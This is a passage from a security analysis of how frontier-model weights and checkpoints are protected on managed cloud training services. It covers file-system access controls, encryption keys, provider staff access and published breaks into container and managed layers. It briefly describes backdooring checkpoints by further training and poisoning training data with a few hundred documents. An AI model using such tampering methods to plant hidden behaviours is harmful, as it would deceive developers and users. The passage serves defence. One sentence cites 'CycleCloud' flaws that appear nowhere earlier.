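FSx may rely on the client for group membership too. In *How does FSx for Lustre handle supplementary POSIX groups without upcall* on AWS re:Post, a customer reports that group permissions worked in tests without a directory where the server could look up membership. That is one customer's experiment, but a developer that protects checkpoints with group permissions should ask AWS how the server verifies membership.

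Root squash is the usual defense against a hostile root user. The server treats any request from root as coming from an account with few privileges, often "nobody", but leaves requests from other users unchanged. Suppose the training job runs as user 5001 and an intruder gets root on one of its worker nodes. The server won't let the intruder read the checkpoints as root, but will once the intruder runs a program as user 5001.

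Root squash is still worth turning on because it protects files that belong to root and stops an administrator on one worker node from accidentally deleting everyone's work. FSx and Google's Managed Lustre both leave it off by default, so root on any connected machine can read and delete everything until the customer turns it on. Customers can exempt machines by network address, for example to let an administrator's machine act as root.

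The providers disagree about how much protection root squash gives. Microsoft's *Configure root squash settings for Azure Managed Lustre file systems* presents it as an important defense against "untrusted or compromised clients". Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* calls the checks "best effort" and "not intended to be a security guarantee", which is more accurate. It warns that a user might impersonate an exempt machine's address, and advises customers to disable the network feature that makes this possible. Google recommends that customers rely mainly on firewall rules and trusted machine images, and avoid giving users root.

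Lustre has a stronger control called a nodemap, which applies rules to a group of client machines. Administrators can use one to restrict the group to a single subdirectory or to a read-only mount, according to the Lustre Wiki's *UID/GID Mapping*. A nodemap can also translate user IDs (UIDs). *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) gives an example for a shared file system that adds 100,000 to every UID from one customer's machines. User 5001 on those machines becomes user 105001 on the file system, and so cannot match the owner of another customer's files.

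These rules depend on their settings. In *Lustre Nodemap Update*, Vef (2025) explains that the "admin" setting leaves root as root and the "trusted" setting accepts the client's UIDs unchanged. Vef reserves the use of both together for servers and administrators' machines. If ordinary worker nodes had both settings and no subdirectory limit or translation, anyone with root on a node would have unrestricted access to the whole file system.

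By default, Lustre chooses a machine's nodemap by its network address, which an intruder with root may be able to change. Buisson accepts addresses as proof only if users cannot become root. Otherwise, the administrator can give each group of machines a shared secret key. The client signs its connection request with this key, and the server checks the signature using the key of the group that the address belongs to. If an intruder uses an address from another group, the keys do not match and the server refuses the connection.

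In 2025 Buisson was developing a version that identifies the group from the sealed request and ignores the address. Administrators could then move a customer to different machines without updating lists of addresses. But an intruder who copied the key could use it from any machine that could reach the servers over the network, unless the administrator had banned that machine's address.

The shared key identifies a group of machines but not the person using them. Lustre also supports Kerberos, a system in which each user proves their identity with their own credential (Buisson, 2019, *Lustre & Security*). With Kerberos, an intruder with root on a node cannot impersonate a user just by picking their UID, but can still steal the credentials of whoever is using that node. If the training job is running there, its credential is enough to read its checkpoints.

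A customer of a managed Lustre service does not run the servers, so it can use nodemaps or Kerberos only if the provider offers them. Lustre can log attempts to open files, including failed ones, with the UID and the machine's address. The client machine supplies the UID, so an investigator should not treat it as proof of who tried to open the file.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

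Encryption at rest protects data on disks, for example if someone steals one. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between machines over the network. Encryption in use keeps data unreadable to the machine's administrators while a program processes it, and requires confidential computing hardware.

According to AWS's *Data encryption in Amazon FSx for Lustre*, FSx always encrypts data at rest. It encrypts data in transit automatically, but only between its own servers and to machine types that support this, so a developer should check the type it rents. FSx decrypts the data before it reaches the application, so encryption doesn't stop someone who has mounted the file system and passed the permission checks from reading it. Encrypting checkpoints before they leave the training job would protect them in storage, but only if the storage service can't access the key.

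A customer-managed key stays in the provider's key service, but the customer writes the policy that sets who may use it to decrypt data. Customers can choose such a key for persistent FSx file systems, but AWS supplies the key for "scratch" file systems, which developers use for temporary data. A developer that saves checkpoints to a scratch file system to gain speed therefore can't choose a customer-managed key there.

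FSx needs permission to decrypt with the customer's key, both to operate and to copy data to or from an encrypted bucket. navify's *FSx Data Repository Association (DRA) Setup Guide*, the company's instructions for linking FSx to buckets in other accounts, tells administrators to give FSx's role access to both the bucket and its key. An attacker who controlled that role could have the key service decrypt the checkpoints without needing a copy of the key, because the policy allows the role to make that request.

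Until August 2025, customers could encrypt the disks on HyperPod worker nodes only with keys that HyperPod owned. AWS then added support for customer-managed keys on both the main disk, which holds the operating system, and an optional second disk (*SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes*, 2025). These keys require the continuous provisioning mode and do not cover Lustre or S3, where developers keep most checkpoints.

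Since the nodes run in AWS's account, the customer has to share the key across accounts through grants, which permit a particular party to use a key. According to AWS's *Customer managed Amazon KMS key encryption for SageMaker HyperPod*, the customer's role must be able to create grants so that HyperPod can add machines and install updates. HyperPod can then replace a faulty machine at night without waiting for the customer to approve the use of the key, but an attacker who controlled HyperPod could also use the key without that approval.

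AWS also warns that if a customer uses one key for several groups of machines and revokes the grant for one group, HyperPod may still be able to add and update machines in that group through the other grants. AWS recommends a different key for each group. In an emergency, the customer can disable the key or deny access in the key's policy. Customers cannot move an existing group to a new key, so they have to create another group and delete the old one.

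Customer-managed keys still limit the damage if someone obtains a copy of the disk but has no permission to use the key. The key service's logs may reveal unusual use, and disabling the key can make stored copies unreadable. However, disabling the key cannot recover weights that an attacker has already read, and a disk in use may stay readable for some time because the machine's host keeps a working key in memory.

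### Tampering with checkpoints and training data

An attacker who can write to storage can do harm without stealing anything. The simplest attack is to delete the checkpoints, which would destroy weeks of the developer's computing work. Automatic copying to S3 does not necessarily help, because FSx can also copy deletions. The backup protects against deletion only if the S3 bucket keeps old versions and the identity that writes new versions cannot delete the old ones.

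An attacker could also alter the weights by taking a recent checkpoint, training it a little further to add a hidden behavior, and putting it back. The job would load the altered version when it next restarted after a hardware failure. Developers might notice a sudden change in the training statistics, and later training might weaken the new behavior. However, researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that some hidden behaviors they had deliberately trained into models survived later safety training.

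Tampering with training data is a slower route. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. That number stayed roughly constant even though the larger models trained on much more data. The planted behavior was only producing gibberish after a certain phrase, and the researchers did not test frontier-size models, so the result does not establish how many documents a more dangerous behavior would take. But someone with write access to the whole training set could add far more than 250.

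A checkpoint file can also run malicious code on the machine that loads it, because some formats can contain code as well as numbers. In April 2025, the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used training library, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) that let a malicious checkpoint run code even when the developer had turned on the option meant to accept only weights. An attacker who could write to the checkpoint storage could have taken over each machine that loaded the file. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Developers can also use formats such as safetensors, which store only numbers and a description of them.

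Tampering can spread in both directions across a link between Lustre and S3. According to AWS's *Linking your file system to an Amazon S3 bucket*, a link with automatic import and export copies changes each way, and FSx does not prevent conflicting writes. Someone who could write only to the bucket could therefore change files that the training job reads from Lustre. AWS turns on both directions by default for links created in its web console, but not for those created with its command-line tool.

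Most developers do not need to both import and export the same files. A developer could set the link for training data to import only, so that an intruder on a worker node cannot change the originals in S3. They could set the link for checkpoints to export only, so that an intruder in the bucket cannot alter the checkpoints the job resumes from. Mounting the training data read-only would also protect the copy on Lustre from intruders without root.

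Encryption at rest does not reliably reveal tampering. FSx encrypts data with XTS, which does not check whether the data has been changed. Lustre's own client-side file encryption has a similar limit. Its documentation does not guarantee authenticity if an attacker has altered the storage while the file system was offline (Buisson, 2020, *lustre*).

A developer can detect changes to a file by calculating its hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does. Hashing a full checkpoint is practical because the machines can share the work. If 1,000 machines each save 14 GB of a 14 TB checkpoint and each hash 1 GB a second, they finish in 14 seconds. Developers can also hash the training data and check each file as the job reads it.

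An attacker who can replace a checkpoint can also replace a hash stored beside it, so the developer should sign the list of hashes with a private key that the storage system cannot reach. The job then verifies the signature and hashes before loading anything. The list should include the name of the run and the training step, and the developer should keep a separate record of the latest step. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint whose signature is still valid.

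A signature shows that nobody has changed the checkpoint since the developer signed it. An intruder with root on the worker nodes could change the weights in memory before the job saved them, and the signing system would sign the altered weights. The intruder could also disable signature verification when the job restarted. Signing protects well against someone who controls only the storage. To catch an attacker who controls the managed layer, the developer would need to verify checkpoints on a machine that the layer doesn't control and compare the model's behavior with that of earlier versions.

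## What the provider's staff can reach and what a customer can check

The provider's engineers maintain the computers that run a managed control plane. An engineer with unrestricted access to the API server's machine could run commands in the training job's container or obtain credentials for the job's checkpoint bucket. A spy who recruited that engineer, or a thief who stole the engineer's login, could do the same.

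AWS, Google and Microsoft all restrict their staff. Some of their controls prevent access, some limit what staff can do with it, and others only reveal it afterwards. Detecting a theft of model weights is much less useful than preventing it, because a developer cannot take back a copied model. A log entry may still help the developer remove the intruder before the intruder copies the next checkpoint.

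### AWS's eight claims

AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* makes eight claims about the company's staff and EKS. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What AWS claims |
|---|---|
| Control-plane machines | Staff have no technical means of opening an interactive session on one. They also have no means of reading, copying or changing customer content there. |
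| Internal administrative interfaces | Staff cannot use them to reach customer content on worker nodes. Every use requires authentication and authorization, and AWS logs and audits it. More than one person must review and approve any change to the interfaces. |
| The Kubernetes API server | Staff can reach it only through these interfaces, without access to customer content. Customers who turn on audit logs can see what staff do there. |
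| Backups of etcd | Staff cannot read customer content in the backups or obtain the plaintext encryption keys. |
| Software | Control-plane machines run only tested software from a trusted deployment pipeline, and staff cannot install anything outside it. |

An administrator normally logs in to a machine and types whatever commands they like. AWS's engineers instead send requests to the administrative interfaces, which accept only commands on a fixed list and check the details supplied with each one. Such a list might let an engineer restart a stalled program but not copy the contents of its memory.

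An engineer who wanted to add a more powerful command would need other reviewers to approve it. New software, which AWS installs through an automated pipeline, also needs their approval. A dishonest engineer would therefore need an accomplice or a malicious change that looked harmless. An outsider who stole an engineer's login would also be limited to the commands on the list.

Customers can see in their audit logs what AWS staff do through the API server, but AWS keeps the records of other actions on the control-plane machines in its own systems.

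### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to assess the claims. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025) confirmed all eight. NCC Group began the work in the second quarter of 2025 and published the results on November 12 (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025).

The work took six calendar weeks, including planning. Natesan and Leadbeater interviewed senior members of the EKS team, asked for evidence, and used an AWS system to read the company's internal design documents without taking copies. They found only one way for staff to interact with control-plane machines. Only EKS engineers can use it, and they get access by temporarily joining an on-call group. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these controls, whereas Google and Microsoft both make exceptions for emergencies.

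Natesan and Leadbeater reviewed the design and found "no architectural gaps that would directly compromise the security claims". They did not test a running system, and they say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the implementation matches the design. AWS accurately calls the work an architecture review, but it also says the report "validates" AWS's claims, which a buyer could misread as meaning that someone had tried to break in and failed.

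Natesan and Leadbeater accept that the administrative interfaces cannot reach customer content on worker nodes because a list of permitted commands restricts what engineers can run. But their review did not cover the commands on the list or the code that checks them, which is its most important omission. They established that AWS's design includes the list, but not that every command on it is harmless. For instance, a diagnostic command might return more information than its designers intended.

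AWS defines "customer content" as the software and data that customers give it to store or process. The definition excludes resource names, tags, access rules and permissions, and AWS told the reviewers that its engineers need controlled access to some of this excluded information for troubleshooting. The excluded information would not give an attacker the weights, but it could help them identify the training job and the accounts that can read its checkpoints. Natesan and Leadbeater do not list which Kubernetes objects count as content, so a customer should ask AWS whether the definition covers all secrets and complete job definitions.

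### An attacker inside AWS's automation

Natesan and Leadbeater considered only AWS personnel as possible attackers. They explicitly excluded others, such as machine service accounts with access to the control plane and worker nodes. A service as large as EKS needs such accounts because software has to create API servers, update them and replace their keys without waiting for an engineer.

An outside attacker who broke into one of these programs could act under its identity. They might never use the interfaces that restrict AWS's engineers, in which case the command list would not stop them. The NCC Group review provides no evidence about how far they could get.

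The exclusion also weakens the assurance about staff, because it leaves out who can obtain the machine accounts' credentials. An engineer who obtained one might be able to pose as a program and avoid the command list. Natesan and Leadbeater looked for other routes into the control plane and found none, but it is hard to see how they could have ruled out this one without examining those accounts.

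The deployment pipeline raises a similar problem. Having several people review a change makes it harder for one engineer to slip in malicious code, but it may not stop an attacker who alters the program after approval, on the system that builds the software from source code. An attacker who succeeded might reach many customers' clusters through an ordinary update. Natesan and Leadbeater examined the approval process but did not review the pipeline in detail.

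These omissions don't show that AWS's automation is weak, and AWS may well protect it better than most companies could. A developer worried about state attackers should still ask which machine accounts can change an API server or issue its certificates, and how AWS checks that finished software matches the source code its staff reviewed.

The eight claims cover EKS but do not mention HyperPod, Systems Manager or FSx. HyperPod can create a worker node and run code on it as root, Systems Manager can open root sessions on those nodes, and FSx stores checkpoints. AWS says that the same staff controls protect the EKS control plane however the customer runs its worker nodes. It leaves customers responsible for configuring those nodes securely, except in EKS Auto Mode and Fargate, where AWS manages more of the work. A HyperPod customer therefore cannot rely on NCC Group's review for the parts of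 the managed layer closest to the weights.

### Google's approach to staff access

According to Google Cloud's *Verify Google connections to the GKE control plane*, Google's engineers and support staff may need administrative access to the control-plane machines, for example while troubleshooting. Google offers customers two main tools for overseeing this access. Access Transparency logs what Google personnel do with customers' content, and Access Approval lets customers require that Google get their consent first.

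Google's internal controls also require employees to have a trusted device, a physical security key and a valid reason, among other conditions, before they can access customer data (Google Cloud, 2025). One passage in the document states that nobody can access this data without a second employee's approval, but another requires that approval only "if required by the tools". A customer should ask which rule applies to GKE's control-plane machines.

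Access Approval is the strongest of these controls for a customer because it can prevent access. When an engineer asks to see the customer's data, the customer receives a message and can approve or refuse. However, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google may approve the request automatically during an urgent outage and record that it did so. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* confirms that emergency access can override a customer's approval policy. Google still restricts which engineers can get in during an outage, but the customer may learn about the access only from the log.

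Google turns off automatic approval for customers of certain products that meet European data rules. Other customers can require approvals signed with a key they manage and combine this with Key Access Justifications, a service that gives a reason for each request to use the customer's encryption key. Requiring approval slows repairs if the control plane fails at night and nobody is awake to approve access. That could be expensive for a developer with thousands of idle accelerators, so it would need its own staff on call to answer these requests.

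Customers can also choose less control. Harrison (2025), a product manager at Google, announced an audit-only mode for Access Approval, meant to spare administrators from constantly reviewing requests, many of which involve non-sensitive data. A developer whose cluster holds frontier weights should keep the version that requires approval.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases that produce no log entry, and the same exclusions apply to Access Approval. They include cases where the law forbids Google from notifying the customer, and access by Google's standard automated systems. Google argues that more than one person has reviewed the code of these systems and that no human can see the content they handle. If an employee uses an automated system to reach content, Google counts it as human access and logs it.

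Leaving automated systems' activity out of the customer's log is reasonable for routine work such as checking files for corruption. But if an intruder took over one of these systems, their activity might look like its normal work and never appear in the log. Google has a defense that NCC Group's review does not describe at AWS. Binary Authorization for Borg checks that software has passed review before it runs on Google's internal clusters. According to Google Cloud, this makes it harder for an employee, or someone using a compromised account, to reach customer data alone. Like AWS's description of its pipeline, this comes from the provider, and customers cannot inspect the system.

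Google's documentation is also inconsistent about whether customers have to turn on Access Transparency. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* says it is on by default for every organization, but the GKE instructions tell customers to enable it. An administrator should check the setting before relying on the logs.

### GKE control plane authority

GKE offers further checks under the name "control plane authority". Google Cloud presents them mainly as tools for regulated industries, but they also suit a developer protecting valuable weights. Customers must contact Google's sales team to use most of them, but can check machine integrity at no extra charge on any cluster running version 1.29 or later.

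| Control | What it does about misuse | How it depends on Google |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own certificate authorities and signing keys | Limits it, because an intruder may be able to use the keys but should not be able to copy them | Google's key and certificate services hold the keys |
| The customer's own disk keys | Prevents a thief who has only a disk or backup from reading it | Google's key service allows the decryption |
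| Connection and login logs | Reveals when someone connects to a control-plane machine | Google produces and stores the logs |
| Machine integrity checks | Mainly reveals altered start-up software or an unfamiliar machine image | Google produces the logs and signs the image records |
| Identity issuance logs | Reveals which certificates and tokens the cluster has issued | Google produces and stores the logs |

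Customer-held keys limit an intruder the most. As Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE* describes, the customer creates a service-account signing key and four certificate authorities in Google's key and certificate services, then lets GKE's service agent, the identity GKE uses in the customer's projects, use them. The customer can set this up only when creating the cluster.

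An intruder on the API server's machine could probably still request signatures, because the control plane has to request them in normal operation, but would lose that ability once Google removed the intruder. Keeping the private keys in the key service also avoids the uncertainty about whether GKE's default root keys are on the control-plane machines.

In an emergency, the customer can withdraw GKE's permission to use the keys. The cluster then cannot issue new credentials, which would soon interfere with a training job that needed to replace machines. Google recommends keeping the keys in a separate project, under a different team from the one that runs the cluster. Someone who stole a cluster administrator's account would then have no authority over the keys.

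In 14 Google Cloud regions, customers can also supply the keys that encrypt the control plane's boot disks, the disks that hold etcd's data, and Google's internal backup of etcd. As with EKS's encryption of etcd, a running API server can still read the data in etcd. Some GKE clusters keep their state in Spanner, a separate Google database, instead of in etcd on these machines. Google introduced that design for very large clusters, so a developer planning one has reason to ask which keys protect its cluster state.

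### Checking who logged in

Google's engineers connect to control-plane machines through SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux machine over a network. By default, Google records these sessions in an internal system that customers cannot see. With control plane authority, customers can get a log of each incoming network connection to the machines and another of SSH logins. They can then compare both with the Access Transparency logs.

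Suppose a security team finds that someone logged in at 14:20. The team looks for an Access Transparency entry from the previous 15 minutes, which should give the reason for the access. It also looks for a record of the network connection, which should have its own Access Transparency entry from the five minutes before it. If the customer uses Access Approval, the entry should also identify the approval. A login without a matching entry would be a reason to question Google immediately. People rarely need to log in to these machines, so a customer could realistically investigate every login.

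A complete match shows that the login followed Google's procedures, but an engineer could still have misused approved access. For customers who enable control plane authority, Google limits this risk by ending each SSH connection after a single command, which Google Cloud says the customer authorizes. To see that command in detail, the customer needs the enhanced version of these tools, which is available only to organizations on an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Augmented Administrative Access*. A customer not on the list might approve access without knowing exactly what the engineer will run.

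The logs also cover only connections into the machines. A malicious program already running there, perhaps installed through a tampered update, could send data out without creating an entry. The SSH log originates in the login software on the machine itself, so an intruder with root might be able to suppress later entries. A developer can reduce the danger by promptly copying the logs to a system outside Google, where the intruder cannot delete them.

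### Checking the machines and their signatures

A customer can also check what software its control-plane machines started from. GKE compares each machine's start-up sequence with a known good one and logs whether it passed, along with the machine image used. According to Google Cloud's *Verify GKE control plane VM integrity*, Google publishes a signed record for each of its images on GitHub. The customer can find the record for its image and check the signature with an open tool.

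Publishing the records makes it harder to give one customer a secretly altered image. The attacker would have to publish a record for the altered image, which outsiders might notice, or falsify the log so that it named a genuine image. But a valid record shows only that the image passed Google's checks, and customers cannot inspect the source code. The checks also stop once the operating system has started, so they would not detect an intruder who changed the API server while it was running. Hardware attestation of the training machines raises similar questions about who signs the evidence.

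Identity issuance logs help with a different kind of attack, in which someone obtains a valid certificate or token and uses it to pose as the training job. For each token, a customer can follow a trail through three logs:

1. The API server's log gives the ID of the token that someone used to make a request.
2. GKE's issuance log lists the same ID, with a hash of the contents that GKE sent for signing.
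3. The key service's log shows which key signed that hash.

According to Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage*, an investigation typically starts with suspicious activity in the API server's log. That would miss a thief who used a token only to obtain storage credentials, because Google's identity system accepts the token without any request to the API server. A developer should therefore also check the key service's log for signatures that have no matching entry in GKE's log. A large cluster issues too many tokens to check by hand, so the developer would have to automate this.

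Even then, an intruder in the control plane could have GKE issue a token in the normal way. All three logs would match, and the only clue might be that the requests came at an odd time or in unusual numbers. Google keeps the issuance logs for 400 days, which is long enough to investigate most intrusions that are discovered late, and customers can store copies elsewhere to keep them longer.

Google supplies all of these logs, but different systems write them. An attacker who controlled one cluster's API server could falsify that server's log without being able to change the key service's record of what it signed. Comparing the logs can therefore help detect an attacker who controls only one part of Google's systems. If the attacker also controlled Google's logging and key services, the customer would need evidence from outside Google, such as its own records of network traffic leaving its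 storage.

### Microsoft and the specialized GPU clouds

Microsoft's approach resembles Google's. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, engineers have no standing access to customer content and must request temporary privileges. Customers who turn on Customer Lockbox can approve or refuse requests for direct access to their data. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires.

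Microsoft's list of services that Lockbox supports includes Azure Kubernetes Service, virtual machines and Azure Storage, but not Azure Managed Lustre. A developer that keeps checkpoints in Managed Lustre should ask whether Lockbox covers them. The developer should also ask which parts of the Kubernetes control plane count as customer data.

Lockbox does not apply to emergencies that fall outside Microsoft's standard procedures, to legal demands for data, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to diagnose a fault. Microsoft says such accidents rarely expose meaningful quantities of data. Customers also need an Azure support plan to use Lockbox, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, warns that this could exclude those who buy support from another company.

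Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)* also describes a preview feature for governments and other customers with strict sovereignty requirements, which logs when Microsoft engineers used temporary access to reach a customer's resources. Microsoft warned that the feature might change substantially before release, so customers should check whether it is available to them.

This comparison leaves out specialized GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, so it can't be used to judge how well they control their staff. Their customers also need to know whether engineers can log in to the API server or the worker nodes, who approves that access, what happens in an emergency, and whether the customer receives a log. Where the provider repairs physical machines, the customer should also ask whether technicians can start a machine from their own software, and whether the provider erases the local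 disks first. Customers of every provider should ask which automated systems have the same powers as the staff, and who outside the company has tested those systems.

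## Known breaks into provider-run layers, and what dedicated hardware changes

Outside researchers have tested some providers' automated systems, usually by opening an ordinary customer account and seeing what they could access from it. Some reached other customers' workloads, and others found credentials that the provider used in many customers' clusters.

Most of the cases here come from managed services that run on Kubernetes, but none is a break into HyperPod or into the control plane of EKS or GKE. They therefore show how a managed layer can fail, but not how often the products used for frontier training fail. Several of the attacks began with a program the attacker was entitled to run, such as a training job. Providers can't forbid customers from running their own programs, because that is the service they sell.

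A dedicated cluster, whose worker nodes serve no other customer, protects a developer from attackers who need to run code on the same machine, but many of the attackers in the known breaks did not need to.

### Escapes from a shared machine

Containers on one machine share a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. If the software that starts containers has a flaw, a program inside one container may be able to break out and take over the machine, including everyone else's containers.

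On machines with Nvidia GPUs, that software often includes the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPUs. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that the company disclosed in July 2025. To exploit it, an attacker had to get their own container image running on a machine with the toolkit. When the container started, a helper program with root privileges on the machine accepted settings from the image. A malicious image could use those settings to run the attacker's code as root outside the container.

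The flaw scored 9.0 on the ten-point severity scale. Nvidia's advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) quoted, lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results. Wiz's researchers reported the flaw on May 17 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia published its advisory on July 15. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw. Wiz does not report any misuse.

Wiz considers the danger greatest where several customers run containers on the same GPU machines. A dedicated cluster avoids that sharing, but its developer could still run a malicious image. Engineers often build their training containers on public images, and an attacker who had tampered with one could have gained root on the developer's worker nodes. A researcher whose account allowed only unprivileged containers could also have gained root. Kubernetes' Restricted rules would probably not have stopped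 either of them, because the container did not require any special privileges.

The toolkit is part of the software on the worker node, so whoever builds the machine image normally has to install the fix.

Wiz had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, a year earlier. Its researchers conclude that containers alone do not isolate customers well enough, and that a provider should add at least one stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

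Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that runs customers' containers without giving them a cluster to manage, already kept each customer's containers on separate virtual machines in 2021. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) describes how researchers broke out of their container that November and reached a machine that held no other customer's containers. They looked for a way into the rest of the cluster until Microsoft updated the outdated software their escape depended on, then ended their research. Microsoft completed the fix in January 2022. Separate virtual machines therefore contained this escape, although the researchers had not finished trying to get further.

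### Components with too much power

*Finding Azurescape* describes how another team, Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, started from the same position in the same service earlier in 2021 and took over a whole cluster. The cluster had about 120 nodes and ran about 100 customer pods. Each customer's containers had their own virtual machine, and connections between customers' machines failed, probably because of a firewall.

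The researchers first escaped from their container through publicly known flaws in the container software Microsoft was using, a version from October 2016. This gave them root on their own virtual machine but no access to anyone else's. Microsoft had expected customers to get that far and used the virtual machine to contain them.

The more serious fault was in the bridge, a component that Microsoft had added. When a customer asked to run a command in their own container, the bridge passed the request to that customer's machine and included its own service-account token, which the machine's kubelet did not need. Anyone with root on the machine could copy the token and use it to run commands in any pod in the cluster, including the API server's pod. From there, an attacker could control every customer's containers and steal their secrets and private images.

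Microsoft changed the bridge to stop it sending the token. Unit 42 then found a second way to make the bridge run commands on the API server, which Microsoft also fixed. The bridge had trusted an address that a customer's machine could alter.

Unit 42 knew of no attack that had used these faults. According to TechTarget, a technology news outlet, Microsoft notified the customers whose containers had run on the same clusters as the researchers' and said the rest did not need to act. Unit 42 advised all customers to revoke privileged credentials they had put on the service before August 31, 2021. Unit 42's advice was more prudent, because Microsoft's relied on nobody else having found the faults first, even though some of the software involved was years out of date.

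Azurescape, as Unit 42 named the attack, shows the limits of dedicated machines. The victims had their own machines but shared an API server. EKS and GKE give each cluster its own control-plane machines, so a stolen token of this kind would normally give an attacker only one customer's cluster. An attacker who compromised a provider component holding credentials for many clusters could still reach several customers.

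In Wiz's *SAPwned*, researchers signed up as customers of AI Core, SAP's service for training and deploying models, and began their attack from an ordinary training job. SAP's admission control rejected dangerous options, such as running a container as root, but allowed two settings that let them bypass the restrictions on their job's network traffic.

Several services on the internal network required no password, including six file shares and a server that installed software on the Kubernetes cluster. The file shares held customers' code and training data in folders labeled by customer ID. The researchers used the server to make themselves cluster administrators, which would have let them read and alter other customers' models and take the keys to those customers' accounts with AWS and other providers. They also obtained credentials for changing the container images in SAP's own registries,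 the stores from which clusters download their software.

The researchers reported this to SAP on January 25, 2024. SAP issued a first fix on February 16, but the researchers bypassed it 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by May 15, and Wiz says the research did not compromise any customer data.

If SAP had given each customer a separate cluster and separate file storage, the researchers could not have reached other customers' jobs so easily, but they would still have had the registry credentials. An attacker with those credentials could have put malicious code in an image that SAP installs for its customers, and a dedicated cluster would have received it in an ordinary update.

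### Provider identities inside the customer's account

Google services other than GKE also use service agents to act in customers' projects. Two reports from 2026 describe how a customer's less trusted programs or users could obtain a service agent's powers in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* concerns AI agents that customers deploy on Vertex AI. An attacker would have to get a malicious agent into a customer's project, for example by publishing one that looked useful enough for a developer to deploy. The malicious agent could then obtain the service agent's credentials, which by default allowed it to read every storage bucket in the project. If the customer kept checkpoints there, the malicious agent could have copied them, even if it had been deployed for something unrelated to training.

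The same credentials also gave access to some of Google's private container images. After reviewing the report, Google told Unit 42 that the service agent could not alter the images used in production, which rules out the supply-chain attack that was possible at SAP. Google changed how customers deploy these agents, explained the permissions in its documentation, and advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions. Customers who don't read that advice may keep more access than they need.

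*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) found that default settings also let users with few privileges take over service agents in Ray on Vertex AI. Ray is a framework for spreading machine learning work across many machines, so this case is closer to training. An attacker with a junior employee's stolen password could gain Google's more powerful identity in the same project.

Neither attack needed another customer's machine, so reserving every accelerator in the project would have made no difference. Keeping checkpoints in a separate project, away from services that don't need them, would have limited what the agent in Unit 42's test could read.

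### Credentials shared between machines or customers

When a provider adds a worker node to a Kubernetes cluster, the new machine needs a certificate from the cluster's certificate authority. To get one, it has to show that it belongs to the cluster. Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) used to put a token for this purpose in each new machine's start-up configuration.

*"WireServing" Up Credentials* (McClendon, McNamara and Paullus, 2024) reported that a program in any pod could download that configuration and read the token, even without root. The flaw affected clusters with a particular combination of Azure network settings. The token let its holder obtain a certificate for any active node and read the secrets used by the workloads there. By repeating this for each node, an attacker could collect every secret in use on the cluster. If one of those secrets was a permanent key to the checkpoint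 storage, the attacker could download the weights without having had access to the training job.

Microsoft fixed the underlying fault. Customers could also have prevented the attack with network rules that let pods reach only the services they needed. McClendon and colleagues do not report any misuse.

The researchers contrast AKS with GKE, where a new machine proves its identity with a signed statement from a virtual security chip. An intruder in a pod would need root on the machine to get the statement, and could use it only to get that machine's certificate. GKE has used this method by default for new clusters since January 2021. The researchers work for Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, so they had a commercial reason to make the comparison, but the difference in design is real, because the AKS secret works for every machine and is therefore much more useful to a thief.

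The AKS flaw exposed one customer's cluster at a time. Unit 42's *Dirty DAG*, published in December 2024, describes a certificate that Microsoft used in many customers' clusters for its managed version of Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs. Microsoft gave each customer a separate Kubernetes cluster for this service, so the machines were already dedicated to one customer.

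The attacker in this case needed write access to a customer's Airflow job files, perhaps through a leaked password for the customer's code repository. Microsoft gave the pods that ran those jobs full administrator rights over the cluster by default, and customers could not change this setting. The researchers could therefore take control of the cluster and gain root access to its machines by altering one file.

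The cluster also ran agents for Geneva, Microsoft's internal monitoring service. The agents authenticated with a certificate that was stored in the cluster and was the same for every Airflow deployment. The researchers used it to obtain access keys for storage and data streams belonging to Microsoft's own systems, and found they could write to both. An intruder could have used this access to send Microsoft false log entries while changing the customer's cluster.

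Microsoft classified the flaws as low severity. Replying to the report about administrator rights, it stressed that the problem was "isolated to the researcher's cluster alone". This was true of those rights, but it does not address the finding about the Geneva certificate. However, Unit 42 did not show that the certificate gave access to other customers' job data, let alone to model weights. Unit 42 credits Microsoft with helping to resolve the issues, but does not describe the fixes or say whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

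Monitoring certificates are important to protect, as are an API server's signing keys. The provider relies on monitoring to notice a break-in, so an intruder who can falsify the monitoring records has more time to copy each new checkpoint.

### A flaw in the upload tool

CycleCloud's account flaws showed how a management tool can give an attacker control of the machines it manages. A tool that only moves files can be as dangerous. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (June 2026) is about Google's Python library for Vertex AI. Developers use the library to upload trained models, among other things.

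If a developer did not name a storage bucket for the upload, the library built a name from the project ID and region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker could have worked out the name and created the bucket first. The attacker needed only their own Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often easy to find. The attack failed if the developer had named a bucket or if the default one already existed in that region.

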